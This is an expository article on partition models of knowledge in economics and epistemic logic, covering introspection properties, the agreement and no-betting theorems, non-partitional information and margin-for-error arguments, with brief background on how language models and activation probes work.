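# Limits of partition models for describing what AI systems know

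## What is a partition model of knowledge?

A partition model of knowledge is a mathematical description of what someone knows. It lists the ways the world might be and sorts them into groups. The person can tell which group the actual world belongs to but cannot tell the members of that group apart, so she knows exactly those things that are true in every member of the group. Economists and game theorists use the model to describe traders, bidders and players who act on partial information. Logicians and computer scientists use an equivalent version written in formal logic. Both versions assume that the person knows everything that follows from what she knows, and that whenever she doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't. A large literature deals with agents who fall short of this ideal. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are a recent candidate for being described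 with partition models.

### States, events and knowledge

Every partition model begins with a *state space* Ω, the set of all states of the world that the model considers. A state ω specifies everything relevant to the situation, and exactly one state is the true one. An *event* is a subset of Ω. For example, the event "it rains" is the set of all states in which it rains (Moscati, 2007, *Interactive and common knowledge of information partitions*). Two descriptions that hold in exactly the same states therefore describe the same event, even if their wording differs.

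Suppose someone rolls a die out of an agent's sight and truthfully tells her only whether the number is odd or even. The state space is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, and its 64 subsets are the events. Her information sorts the six states into two *cells*, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. These cells form an *information partition* because they do not overlap, together they cover the whole state space, and the agent cannot tell apart the states within a cell.

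The *possibility correspondence* P expresses the same information in another form. For each true state ω, P(ω) is the set of states that the agent then considers possible. Here P(1), P(3) and P(5) are all {1, 3, 5}, while P(2), P(4) and P(6) are all {2, 4, 6}. A *partition model* is one whose possibility correspondence comes from a partition in this way. But the definition of P allows any set of states for each state, and most such assignments do not come from a partition.

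The *knowledge operator* K turns an event E into the event that the agent knows E:

K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}

In other words, she knows E at a state if E holds in every state she considers possible there. For example, let the event A be "the number is not a six", which is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. The odd cell lies inside A but the even cell does not, so K(A) = {1, 3, 5}. After a two or a four, A is true but she does not know it. If the event B is "the number is greater than three", which is {4, 5, 6}, neither cell lies inside B, so K(B) is the empty set ∅ and she never knows B.

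K(A) is itself a set of states, so K applies to it too. K(K(A)) = K({1, 3, 5}) = {1, 3, 5}, so whenever she knows that the number is not a six, she knows that she knows it. The set ¬E contains the states outside E. ¬K(A) is {2, 4, 6}, and K(¬K(A)) is also {2, 4, 6}, so after an even throw she knows that she does not know A. For B, the same steps give K(K(B)) = ∅ and K(¬K(B)) = Ω, so after every throw she knows that she does not know B.

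### Six properties of K

The die example has six properties that hold in every partition model. The last column of the table shows what each property requires of P.

| Property | In symbols | In words | Condition on P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessitation | K(Ω) = Ω | She knows whatever holds in every state. | None |
| Monotonicity | If E ⊆ F, then K(E) ⊆ K(F) | She knows whatever follows from something she knows. | None |
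| Conjunction | K(E ∩ F) = K(E) ∩ K(F) | She knows two things together exactly when she knows each of them. | None |
| Truth | K(E) ⊆ E | Whatever she knows is true. | Nondelusion: ω ∈ P(ω) |
| Positive introspection | K(E) ⊆ K(K(E)) | If she knows something, she knows that she knows it. | If ω′ ∈ P(ω), then P(ω′) ⊆ P(ω) |
| Negative introspection | ¬K(E) ⊆ K(¬K(E)) | If she does not know something, she knows that she does not. | If ω′ ∈ P(ω), then P(ω) ⊆ P(ω′) |

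Necessitation, monotonicity and conjunction hold for any possibility correspondence because they follow from the definition of K. Necessitation holds because P(ω) always lies inside Ω. Monotonicity holds because if P(ω) lies inside E, and E lies inside F, then P(ω) lies inside F. Conjunction holds because P(ω) lies inside both E and F exactly when it lies inside their intersection. Together, the three properties amount to logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical truth and every consequence of what she knows, however long the derivation.

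Truth and the two introspection properties do depend on P. Truth requires *nondelusion*, which means the true state is always among those the agent considers possible. Hardly anyone disputes that what is known must be true, but philosophers dispute both introspection properties, especially negative introspection.

### Why the properties amount to a partition

A partition gives K all six properties. P(ω) is the same for every state in a cell, so K(E) is the union of the cells that lie inside E. K leaves any union of cells unchanged, so K(K(E)) = K(E). The complement of a union of cells is also a union of cells, so K(¬K(E)) = ¬K(E). Truth holds because each state belongs to its own cell.

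The other direction starts from an operator K with the six properties and recovers the partition. Hammond (1996), in *How Restrictive Are Information Partitions?*, first rebuilds P from K. Let P(ω) be the overlap of all the events that the agent knows at ω. Necessitation guarantees at least one such event. By conjunction, she knows the overlap itself (with infinitely many states, conjunction must hold for infinite collections of events too). By monotonicity, she knows every event that contains the overlap. So she knows E at ω exactly when P(ω) ⊆ E, which is the original definition of K.

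The conditions on P now follow one at a time, from the fact that at ω the agent knows the event P(ω).

- Truth: since she knows P(ω) at ω, that event is true at ω. So ω ∈ P(ω).
- Positive introspection: at ω she also knows that she knows the event P(ω). She therefore knows it at every state ω′ that she considers possible, which means that P(ω′) ⊆ P(ω).
- Negative introspection: take a state ω′ in P(ω), and suppose that P(ω) contained some state outside P(ω′). Then at ω she would not know the event P(ω′). By negative introspection she would know that she did not, so she would fail to know it at every state in P(ω), including ω′. But at ω′ she does know P(ω′). The supposition is false, and P(ω) ⊆ P(ω′).

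The two inclusions together imply that P(ω′) = P(ω) whenever ω′ ∈ P(ω). If two of these sets share a state, both equal the set assigned to that state, so they equal each other. Different sets therefore never overlap. Nondelusion places every state inside its own set, so the sets cover Ω and form a partition.

Some principles on the list are redundant. Monotonicity follows from conjunction, and positive introspection follows from truth, negative introspection and the other principles. The same result holds in the logicians' version, which replaces P with a relation between states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) matches each principle to a feature of that relation. The full set of principles, which logicians call S5, corresponds to relations that partition the states into classes.

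### Belief and probability

A belief can be false, so a model of belief drops the truth property. Suppose the person who reports on the die always answers "odd", and the agent trusts him completely. Then P(ω) is {1, 3, 5} at every state, including the even ones. If the die lands on two, she wrongly believes that the number is odd. Both introspection properties still hold, because she has correct beliefs about what she does and doesn't believe. But the states 2, 4 and 6 lie in none of her possibility sets, so the sets don't form a partition of Ω. Logicians usually replace truth with the weaker requirement that P(ω) is never empty, which stops the agent from believing a contradiction. They call the resulting system KD45.

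The model so far has no degrees. An agent either rules a state out or she does not. To add degrees, economists give her a *prior*, a probability for each state before she learns anything, and let her update it on the cell she finds herself in. Her new probability for E, the *posterior*, is the share of the cell's probability that falls within E:

p(E | P(ω)) = p(E ∩ P(ω)) / p(P(ω))

With a fair die, the prior probability of B, a number greater than three, is 1/2. If the agent learns that the number is odd, the posterior is 1/3, because only one of the three odd numbers is greater than three. If she learns that it is even, the posterior is 2/3. The probability of A, "not a six", rises from 5/6 to 1 after "odd", because she then knows A, and any event she knows must have probability 1. But an event can have probability 1 without the agent knowing it. If the prior gives a state zero probability,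 an event that is false in that state can still have probability 1, even though the agent has not ruled the state out. For this reason Moscati treats "belief with probability 1" as a different model with its own formal properties.

### Where the model came from

Hammond credits information partitions to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, who used them to describe what a player can tell about the course of a game. In philosophy, the founding text of the logic of knowledge is Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which analysed knowledge in terms of the possibilities that an agent's information leaves open. Hintikka accepted positive introspection but rejected negative introspection, so his account is not a partition model.

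Economists adopted the model after Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) used it to define common knowledge. Two people have common knowledge of an event if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than both of them knowing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), students each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows until one of them mentions it aloud. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

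Suppose the die lands on two and a second person, Bob, learns only whether the number is greater than three. The first agent, who has heard "even", gives a six a probability of 1/3. Bob, who has heard "not greater than three", gives it 0. The theorem allows this difference because neither knows the other's figure. Once they announce their figures, Bob can infer that the number is even, and the first agent can infer that it is at most three. Both then conclude that it is a two and give a six a probability of 0.

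Game theory needed a tool like this to handle statements about what players know about each other's knowledge. In a four-move centipede game, the usual argument for what rational players will do requires the first player to know that the second knows that he knows she is rational. Such sentences soon become unmanageable in ordinary prose. With partitions, "she knows that Bob knows E" is expressed by applying one operator after another, and the result is a set that anyone can compute. The mathematics is elementary set theory, which economists already knew, and a prior can be updated simply by conditioning on a cell. By 1996, *Knowing Whether* (Hart, Heifetz and Samet) could describe a state space with partitions as the standard model in game theory and economics. In 2007 Moscati still called Aumann's model the prevailing one, and noted that Aumann later explored the parallels between the set-based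 version and the logicians' version in work from 1989 and 1999.

### The parts of a language model

When the subject is a person, it is usually clear whose information the cells describe, but a language model has several parts whose information they could describe, so one has to choose. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts. They normally stay fixed while the model answers questions, and they contain whatever the model has retained from its training text. The *prompt* is the text the model receives on a given occasion, which includes the question and any accompanying instructions and documents.

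The network uses its weights and the prompt to compute *activations*, which are intermediate numbers, one layer after another, and finally a probability for each possible next token. One run through the layers is a *forward pass*. A standard model has a fixed number of layers, so a single forward pass can perform only a limited number of successive steps, however hard the question is. *Chain of thought* loosens this limit by having the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input for later passes, so they can build on earlier results.

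Researchers can also examine the activations directly, commonly with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations. A probe is often just a weighted sum with a cut-off. To build one for truth, for example, researchers run the model on many statements they have labeled true or false, record the activations, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. They then test it on new statements. If it succeeds, the activations contain information that separates these true statements from the false ones. The probe's accuracy alone does not show whether the model uses that information when it answers.

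## What changes when an agent's information does not form a partition?

In a partition model, an agent learns from the signals she does not receive as well as from those she does. Real people often miss what silence could tell them. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, represents such lapses with possibility correspondences that do not come from a partition. In his simplest example, the ozone layer is disintegrating in state a and intact in state b. Disintegrating ozone would emit gamma rays, and scientists who detected the rays would investigate and find the cause. If there are no gamma rays, nobody notices their absence, because nobody thought to look for them, and the scientists remain unsure about the ozone. So:

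P(a) = {a} and P(b) = {a, b}

The two sets overlap but are not equal, so they do not form a partition. The information is *non-partitional*.

Let E be the event {a}, that the ozone is disintegrating. Only P(a) lies inside E, so K(E) = {a}. The event that the agent does not know E is ¬K(E) = {b}. To know at b that she does not know E, she would need P(b) to lie inside {b}, but P(b) also contains a. So K(¬K(E)) = ∅. At b the agent lacks knowledge of E without knowing that she lacks it. For all she knows, she is in state a, where she would know E. Negative introspection fails, while the other five properties of K still hold. (If she knew her own possibility correspondence, she could infer b from the missing gamma rays, and her information would become a partition.)

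Vanderschraaf and Sillari, in *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, find the same structure in the Sherlock Holmes story about a dog that did nothing in the night. If the dog had barked, both Holmes and Watson would have known there was an intruder. When it stays silent, Holmes concludes that there was no intruder but Watson draws no conclusion, so only Holmes's information forms a partition.

### Errors, and knowledge by proof

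Geanakoplos lists six ways in which people depart from the partition model:

- They take signals at face value. A shopper can easily add up the prices in her basket, but she won't work out what the weather must have been around the world to produce those prices.
- They do not notice when nothing happens.
- They ignore unpleasant news.
- They forget.
- They learn some things by proof. A mathematician who finds a proof knows that the theorem is true, but one who finds no proof does not know that it is false.
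- They cannot imagine some of the possible states.

The two-state correspondence fits several of these cases. For example, a gambler's favourite horse could be winning in state a and losing in state b, where he can't face the news. State a could also be one where a theorem is true.

Knowledge by proof differs from the other cases because someone who has no proof and draws no conclusion has not obviously made a mistake. In *Logical Structure of Common Knowledge*, which circulated in the 1980s and appeared in 1993, the economist Hyun Song Shin treated knowledge as provability, so that an agent knows whatever she can deduce from a set of axioms. According to Geanakoplos, Shin suggested that such knowledge need satisfy only nondelusion and positive introspection.

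A simple construction shows why. Suppose the agent has a list of basic facts, each of which she can establish when it is true but cannot refute when it is false. At ω she can use the listed facts that are true there, so P(ω) is the set of states in which all of those facts hold. This set contains ω, which gives nondelusion. If it also contains ω′, then every fact she could establish at ω is also true at ω′, where she may be able to establish more. So P(ω′) ⊆ P(ω), which is the condition for positive introspection. Negative introspection is not guaranteed, because the absence of a proof is not on her list. The ozone example is the case in which the only fact on the list is that the ozone is disintegrating.

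### Nestedness

Geanakoplos adds a third condition to nondelusion and positive introspection (which he calls "knowing that you know"). P is *nested* if, whenever two possibility sets overlap, one contains the other. Every partition is nested, and so is the correspondence in the ozone example.

Nestedness can fail even when the other two conditions hold. Suppose an agent receives two reports, each good (G) or bad (B), and remembers only the good ones. There are four states, GG, GB, BG and BB, and

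P(GG) = {GG}, P(GB) = {GG, GB}, P(BG) = {GG, BG}, P(BB) = Ω.

She never mistakes a bad report for a good one, so she is not deluded. Positive introspection also holds. She is an agent of the provability kind, whose list consists of "the first report is good" and "the second report is good". But the sets {GG, GB} and {GG, BG} share the state GG, and neither contains the other.

Geanakoplos interprets nestedness as a property of memory. After GB this agent recalls only the first report, and after BG she recalls only the second. An agent with nested information instead recalls things in a fixed order. She may remember more on some occasions than on others, but she never remembers a later item without the earlier ones. Geanakoplos proves that every nested and nondeluded correspondence can be equivalently described in this way.

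### When more information hurts

Extra information can never lower the average payoff of an agent with a partition, because she could always act as she would have without it. To see whether this holds without partitions, Geanakoplos assumes that the agent takes her information at face value. In state ω, she updates her prior on the set P(ω) by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. He then calculates her average payoff using what she actually receives in each state.

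His Theorem 1 compares her with an agent who has a coarser partition Q, meaning that P(ω) ⊆ Q(ω) at every state ω. If P satisfies nondelusion, positive introspection and nestedness, she does at least as well on average as she would with Q in every decision. If P violates any of these three conditions, she would do strictly better with some coarser partition in some decision.

His Example 2.1 violates only nestedness. The agent can accept or decline a bet, and declining pays 0.

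| True state | Prior | States she considers possible | Actual payoff of the bet | Expected payoff in her eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2/7 | a, b | −1 | 1/5 |
| b | 3/7 | b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 2/7 | b, c | −1 | 1/5 |

At a, for instance, she gives b a probability of (3/7)/(5/7) = 3/5, so she expects to gain 3/5 − 2/5 = 1/5. She expects to gain in every state, so she always accepts the bet. But its average payoff is −2/7 + 3/7 − 2/7 = −1/7. An agent with no information would calculate this figure and decline. The informed agent loses because the winning state b is in all three of her possibility sets, while each losing state is in only one.

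In Example 2.2, the agent's information is nested but violates positive introspection. The three states are equally likely, P(a) and P(c) are both {a, b, c}, and P(b) is {b, c}. The bet pays −2 at a, −2 at b and 3 at c. At a and c she expects (−2 − 2 + 3)/3 = −1/3 and declines. At b she rules out a, expects (−2 + 3)/2 = 1/2 and accepts. So she bets only at b, where she loses 2, and her average payoff is −2/3. Again she would be better off knowing nothing, since she would then always decline. She accepts at b because she thinks the state might be c, but if it were c, she would not have ruled out a and would decline.

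Delusion can also make information harmful. The agent who always hears and believes that a die has landed on an odd number will always accept a bet that pays 1 on odd numbers and −2 on even ones. She loses 1/2 per bet on average, and she would decline the bet without the reports.

The ozone example satisfies all three conditions. Suppose the two states are equally likely, and a bet pays 1 at a and −2 at b. At a, the agent knows she will win and accepts. At b, she expects (1 − 2)/2 = −1/2 and declines. She earns 1/2 on average, while an agent with no information declines in both states and earns 0. If the loss at b were only 1/2, she would wrongly accept there, because she would expect (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4. But an agent with no information would make the same calculation and accept in both states, so the ozone agent would do no worse.

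The proof of the theorem generalizes this comparison. In the states where the agent learns nothing, she does what an uninformed agent would do. Nestedness and nondelusion divide the remaining states into separate blocks, each of which is a possibility set. Positive introspection ensures that in any state inside a block, she considers only states in that block possible. Within each block, the best single action does at least as well as the uninformed agent's action. The same argument then applies to the smaller sets within each block.

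### Common knowledge and the agreement theorem

Common knowledge requires an infinite series of conditions on what people know about each other's knowledge, but an equivalent definition avoids the series. An event is *self-evident* to an agent if she knows it whenever it happens, that is, if P(ω) lies inside the event for every ω in it. An event is *public* if it is self-evident to everyone. If nobody is deluded, F is common knowledge at ω exactly when some public event contains ω and lies inside F.

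When each person's information forms a partition, an event is public exactly when it is a union of cells in every person's partition. In the die example, one agent learns whether the number is odd or even, and Bob learns whether it is greater than three. A public event that contains 1 must also contain 3 and 5, which the first agent cannot tell apart from 1, and 2, which Bob cannot tell apart from 1. Because it contains 2, it must also contain 4 and 6, which the first agent cannot tell apart from 2. The only nonempty public event is therefore the whole state space, so nothing specific about the throw is common knowledge.

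Public events also give a short proof of Aumann's agreement theorem. Under this theorem, if two people, Alice and Bob, have the same prior and their posteriors for an event E are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Let M be the smallest public event that contains the true state, and let Alice's posterior be q and Bob's be r. Since Alice's posterior is common knowledge, it is q in each of her cells C inside M, so p(E ∩ C) = q·p(C). Adding up these cells gives p(E ∩ M) = q·p(M). In the same way, Bob's cells give p(E ∩ M) = r·p(M), so q = r.

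Under the theorem, two people with the same prior can disagree about an event's probability and both know that they disagree, but their disagreement cannot be common knowledge. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) describes such a case, in which the two people give an event probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3.

In 1985 Michael Bacharach extended Aumann's result from probabilities to decisions, still using partitions. According to *Agreeing on Decisions* (2013), he isolated the properties of conditional probability that the proof relies on and required decision rules in general to satisfy them. The central one is the *sure-thing principle*: if an agent would make the same decision in each of two separate cells, she would also make it knowing only that she was in one or the other.

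### Agreement and betting without partitions

The agreement theorem can fail without partitions, because possibility sets may overlap and summing over them can count a state more than once. Suppose three states are equally likely, with P(a) = {a, b} and P(b) = P(c) = {b, c}. The agent gives {b} a probability of 1/2 in every state, while Bob, who learns nothing, always gives it 1/3. Because these probabilities never vary, both are common knowledge, and the agent and Bob agree to disagree. The agent's posteriors overstate the probability of b because b belongs to both possibility sets.

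David Samet showed in *Ignoring Ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree* (1990) that agents cannot agree to disagree if their knowledge satisfies nondelusion and positive introspection. This result covers agents of the provability kind, even though they lack negative introspection. Geanakoplos found a weaker condition that is also necessary. P is *balanced* if, for every self-evident event, the possibility sets inside it can be given weights so that, at each state in the event, the weights of the sets containing that state add up to 1. For a partition, every cell gets a weight of 1. In Example 2.1, {a, b} and {b, c} get 1 and {b} gets −1, which corrects the double counting of b. In the example with Bob, no weights work, because a requires a weight of 1 on {a, b} and c requires a weight of 1 on {b, c}, which gives b a total of 2.

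Aumann's proof still works when the possibility sets are balanced. The equation p(E ∩ C) = q·p(C) holds for each possibility set C, and it stays true when both sides are multiplied by any weight, even a negative one. Adding the weighted equations again gives p(E ∩ M) = q·p(M).

Ruling out betting takes a stronger condition, because an agent bets when her expected gain is positive, and a negative weight turns a gain into a loss. In Example 2.1, the gains multiplied by the probability of each set are 1/7 on {a, b}, 1/7 on {b, c} and 3/7 on {b}. With the balancing weights, they add up to 1/7 + 1/7 − 3/7 = −1/7, her true average. If Bob has no information and takes the other side, he expects to gain 1/7. Both are then willing to bet in every state, and their willingness is common knowledge. On average she loses money to Bob, even though she knows more than he does in every state. Geanakoplos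 shows that the condition that excludes such bets is *positive balancedness*, which requires weights that are never negative. With such weights, if each side expects to gain on each of its possibility sets, each must also gain on average, which is impossible when one side's gain is the other's loss.

Example 2.2 is positively balanced, because its only nonempty self-evident event is Ω, which is itself a possibility set. Bets can still take place in this example if they need not be common knowledge. Suppose Bob, again without information, always offers to take the other side. The agent accepts only at b, where Bob wins 2. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that each player does the best she can, given her information and a correct view of what the other does in each state. The bet is not common knowledge, because Bob does not know whether the agent will accept, and at b she considers c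 possible, where she would decline.

To rule out every bet in equilibrium, the players need positive introspection and nestedness as well as nondelusion, the same conditions under which information never hurts. The ozone agent meets them, so an agent can ignore bad news without being easy to exploit. If a bet pays her 1 at a and −2 at b, she accepts only at a, where she wins. Bob foresees this and refuses. If her loss at b were only 1/2, she would bet in both states, but Bob would then lose 1/4 on average and would again refuse.

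| Condition, in addition to nondelusion | What it rules out | Example 2.1 | Example 2.2 | Ozone example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancedness | Agreeing to disagree | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Positive balancedness | Common knowledge that people are betting against each other | Fails | Meets it | Meets it |
| Positive introspection and nestedness | Any betting in equilibrium | Fails | Fails | Meets it |

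The conditions become stricter from top to bottom, but even the strictest is weaker than having a partition. Each is also necessary, because if one agent violates it, the behaviour it rules out occurs for some priors, payoffs and other player with a partition. These results all require nondelusion. Without it, errors can even prevent a bet, and *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (2013) constructs a case in which error-free players would agree to a bet in every state, while players with delusions in two of the states would not.

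### The objection that such an agent is merely irrational

These agents are irrational only in a limited way. They misread their signals and then choose the best action given what they take to be possible, so P, the prior and the payoffs still determine what they do, apart from ties. This answers the objection an economist might raise, that a theory without rationality can accommodate anything. Geanakoplos proves that games between such players have a Nash equilibrium under the usual assumptions. The table rules out specific kinds of behaviour, and one observed case could refute a claim that everyone meets the relevant condition.

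Some of these agents even make the same choices as rational ones, so an observer who sees only their choices has no evidence of their errors. Geanakoplos shows that an agent who satisfies nondelusion and positive balancedness, and who always knows which action she is taking, would choose the same actions if she had a partition that told her just enough to carry out her plan.

It is also realistic to assume that people do not correct such errors. In *Correlated Equilibrium with Generalized Information Structures*, Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos (1992) point out that someone reading a newspaper rarely imagines how the article would have read had the facts been different. To do so, she would have to be aware of her own possibility correspondence. They built on the ozone paper, which Geanakoplos first circulated in 1989, and proved that information errors are interchangeable with differences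 in priors. Every player with non-partitional information makes the same choices as some player with a partition but a different prior.

In the ozone case, Geanakoplos describes this second player as someone who knows whether there are gamma rays but starts from the wrong probabilities. The player treats three combinations as equally likely: gamma rays with disintegrating ozone, no gamma rays with disintegrating ozone, and no gamma rays with intact ozone. When there are gamma rays, she is certain that the ozone is disintegrating, and when there are none, she gives it a probability of 1/2, like the original agent. Her mistake is to give any probability to disintegrating ozone without gamma rays, which never occurs.

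Brandenburger and colleagues use this result to explain why people with the same starting beliefs bet against each other. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not. They construct an equilibrium in which both players always expect to gain. The first player wins in two states, each with probability 1/5, and knows it when she does. She loses in four states, each with probability 3/20, but in each of them she also considers one of the winning states possible, so she puts her chance of winning at 4/7 and expects to gain 1/7. The second player has a partition and correctly expects to gain 1/5. However, if neither player is deluded, they can't both be certain of winning, because the one who is about to lose must consider losing possible.

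The theory can also account for behaviour that looks inconsistent. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast and plugged his crew's ears before they sailed past the Sirens, then struggled to get free once he heard the song. In Geanakoplos's model, the song makes Odysseus forget that these singers are dangerous. Beautiful singing is nearly always worth a closer listen, so he tries to steer towards it. He notices the ropes but never asks why they are there. He has himself tied up because he foresees all this while he still remembers the warning. Geanakoplos compares him to people who leave their money at home so that they cannot buy fattening food. The economist Robert Strotz had earlier suggested that Odysseus cared far more about the present than about the future, but Geanakoplos objects that this does not fit a man who constantly planned ahead.

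A more serious objection is that the agent's competence is oddly selective. She fails to learn from a missing signal, yet applies Bayes' rule without error and correctly predicts what other players will do in each state. Geanakoplos concedes that such players could not work out an equilibrium by pure reasoning, though they could keep to an agreement that none of them wants to break. Eddie Dekel and Faruk Gul wrote in 1997 that there are essentially "no results that justify stapling traditional frameworks together with non-partitions".

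Fukuda (2019), in *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets*, quotes their remark and makes the difficulty precise. He imposes three requirements on an agent whose posteriors are ordinary probabilities:

- Her prior for any event equals the average of her posteriors for it.
- She gives probability 1 to whatever she knows.
- She knows her own posteriors.

If there are finitely or countably many states and each has positive probability, these requirements imply that the agent's information forms a partition. So a model that combines non-partitional information with ordinary probabilities violates at least one of the requirements.

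The ozone agent violates two conditions that hold when information forms a partition. First, her prior should equal her average posterior, but her prior for disintegration is 1/2, while her posterior is 1 at a and 1/2 at b, which averages 3/4. Second, she should know her own posterior, but at b she considers a possible, where her posterior would be 1. With the fair die, the posteriors of 1/3 and 2/3 for a number greater than three average 1/2, which equals the prior. The calculations about bets and disagreement still hold for the ozone agent, since they use the prior only to measure how often each state occurs and to update on information taken at face value. But the prior can't also be her forecast of what she will believe later.

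## Can a richer description of the states restore the partition?

The ozone agent could have corrected her mistake by thinking about the missing gamma rays, but more thought does not help someone whose senses are too coarse to register a difference. Hammond takes the classic example from a 1956 paper by the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce. A person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is given 401 cups. The first contains one cube, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. He can't taste the difference between any cup and the next, so he is indifferent between them. But he can easily tell the first cup from the last, and he prefers the first.

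No partition of the cups describes what he can taste. Sharing a cell is transitive, so if a shares a cell with b, and b with c, then a shares a cell with c. If every cup shared a cell with the next, all 401 would be in one cell, and the drinker could not tell the first from the last. Since he can, his indistinguishability relation is intransitive, even though he need not be making any error of reasoning.

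### The thermometer

Suppose an agent glances at a distant thermometer marked in whole degrees. If it shows n, she can't rule out the marks on either side, but she can rule out all the others:

P(n) = {n − 1, n, n + 1}

The scale is long enough that its ends don't matter. Let E be the event {4, 5, 6}. Only P(5) lies inside E, so K(E) = {5}. No possibility set lies inside {5}, so K({5}) = ∅, and therefore K(K(E)) = ∅. At 5 she knows that the temperature is between 4 and 6, but she doesn't know that she knows it, so positive introspection fails. For all she knows, the temperature is 4, and at 4 she would consider 3 possible.

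Negative introspection fails too. At 4 she does not know E, but she considers 5 possible, and at 5 she would know E. So at 4 she doesn't know that she doesn't know E, and the same is true at 6. The ozone agent had positive introspection, but the thermometer agent has neither kind, and her possibility sets are not nested. By Geanakoplos's theorem, she would therefore do better with less information in some decisions.

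For each further level of knowledge, what she knows must hold one degree further in each direction. To know something at 5 degrees, she needs it to hold from 4 to 6. To know that she knows it, she needs it to hold from 3 to 7, and for ten levels of knowledge she needs it to hold from −5 to 15.

The gap between knowing and knowing that one knows looks even wider once probabilities are added. If all temperatures are equally likely beforehand, then at 5 the agent assigns a probability of only 1/3 to her knowing E, because she would know it at just one of the three temperatures she considers possible. If her eyesight were so poor that she could not rule out any mark within ten degrees, the strongest thing she knew would be that the temperature was in a particular range of 21 degrees, and the probability that she knew it would be 1/21. Timothy Williamson (2013) shows in *Very Improbable Knowing*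 that this probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, so someone can know something even when her own evidence makes it almost certain that she does not.

### The margin-for-error argument

The thermometer example assumes that P has this form. Williamson has argued since the 1990s that inexact knowledge must work this way, and Dutant sets out the argument line by line in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*. The short-sighted Mr Magoo looks at a tree that is 100 inches tall and judges its height with an error of up to one inch. Williamson holds that Magoo's knowledge needs a *margin for error*, which means that if the tree is i + 1 inches tall, Magoo does not know that it is not i inches tall. If he judged that it was not i inches tall, he might easily have made the same judgment about a tree that was, and a belief that could easily have been false is not knowledge.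 Equivalently, if Magoo knows that the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall.

Now suppose that Magoo is aware of this principle and that positive introspection holds.

1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. By positive introspection, he knows that he knows this.
3. By the margin principle, he also knows that if he knows the tree is not 0 inches tall, it is not 1 inch tall.
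4. He combines the two and so knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall.
5. The same steps take him to 2 inches, then 3, and eventually to the knowledge that the tree is not 100 inches tall.

But the tree is 100 inches tall, and nobody can know something false. Williamson concludes that positive introspection has to go.

Williamson's argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, so a single grain must be a heap. That paradox depends on the vagueness of the word "heap", but Williamson's argument works even if "know" has a perfectly sharp meaning. Magoo doesn't need to know his exact margin either. If he knows that it is at least a tenth of an inch, smaller steps lead to the same contradiction. The argument also doesn't depend on any weakness in Magoo's reasoning, since it assumes that he draws every conclusion correctly.

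### Putting the perception into the state

Defenders of partitions reply that the states in these examples leave something out. For Hammond, the interesting claim is that the agent's information forms a partition on some state space, perhaps an artificial one. Hammond argues that the partition model was never meant for every state space.

The simplest way to construct a partition is to group states that have the same possibility set. Geanakoplos points out that an agent who was aware of her errors would refine her information in this way. This works for the ozone agent but not for the thermometer. Each temperature has a different possibility set, so every cell would contain a single temperature. The agent would then know the temperature exactly, which she can't do if she mistakes 5 for 6.

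Hammond's solution is to let the same temperature look different on different occasions. He calls the set of states an agent considers possible her *fix*, and allows her to have different fixes in the same state. In the coffee example, he supposes eleven degrees of perceived sweetness. Each corresponds to a range of sugar one cube wide, and each range overlaps the next by half a cube, so most amounts of sugar can produce either of two perceptions. He then redefines a state as a pair of the original state and the agent's fix, and puts pairs with the same fix in the same cell.

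For the thermometer, let the fixes be {k, k + 1} for every whole number k. At 5 degrees, the column sometimes looks to the agent like 4 or 5, and sometimes like 5 or 6. The union of these two fixes is {4, 5, 6}, the original P(5). The new states are pairs such as (5, {4, 5}), and each cell contains two of them.

| Her fix | Cell | Does she know E, that the temperature is 4, 5 or 6? |
|---|---|---|
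| {3, 4} | (3, {3, 4}), (4, {3, 4}) | No |
| {4, 5} | (4, {4, 5}), (5, {4, 5}) | Yes |
| {5, 6} | (5, {5, 6}), (6, {5, 6}) | Yes |
| {6, 7} | (6, {6, 7}), (7, {6, 7}) | No |

K(E) now consists of the four pairs in the two middle cells. Her information forms a partition again, which restores both introspection properties. Her knowledge is still inexact because no cell lies inside the event that the temperature is 5.

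The table also shows why K(E) = {5} in the original model. At 4 degrees, the agent knows E if her fix is {4, 5} but not if it is {3, 4}, and 5 degrees is the only temperature at which she knows E whatever her fix. So the original model describes what the agent is certain to know at a given temperature, while the new one describes what she knows on a particular occasion.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2004), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, reaches a similar construction using the example of a robot that tastes coffee. Its sensor measures sugar in steps of ten grains, with an error of up to four grains, so a cup with 16 grains can give a reading of 1 or 2. Since two cups with equal amounts of sugar can give neighbouring readings, the robot reports two cups as equally sweet if their readings differ by no more than one. These reports are intransitive, because the robot reports readings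 of 1 and 2 as equal, and 2 and 3 as equal, but not 1 and 3. The readings themselves are still distinct. Halpern therefore describes each state by an objective part, such as the amount of sugar, and a subjective part, such as the reading. States with the same subjective part are indistinguishable, and that relation is transitive.

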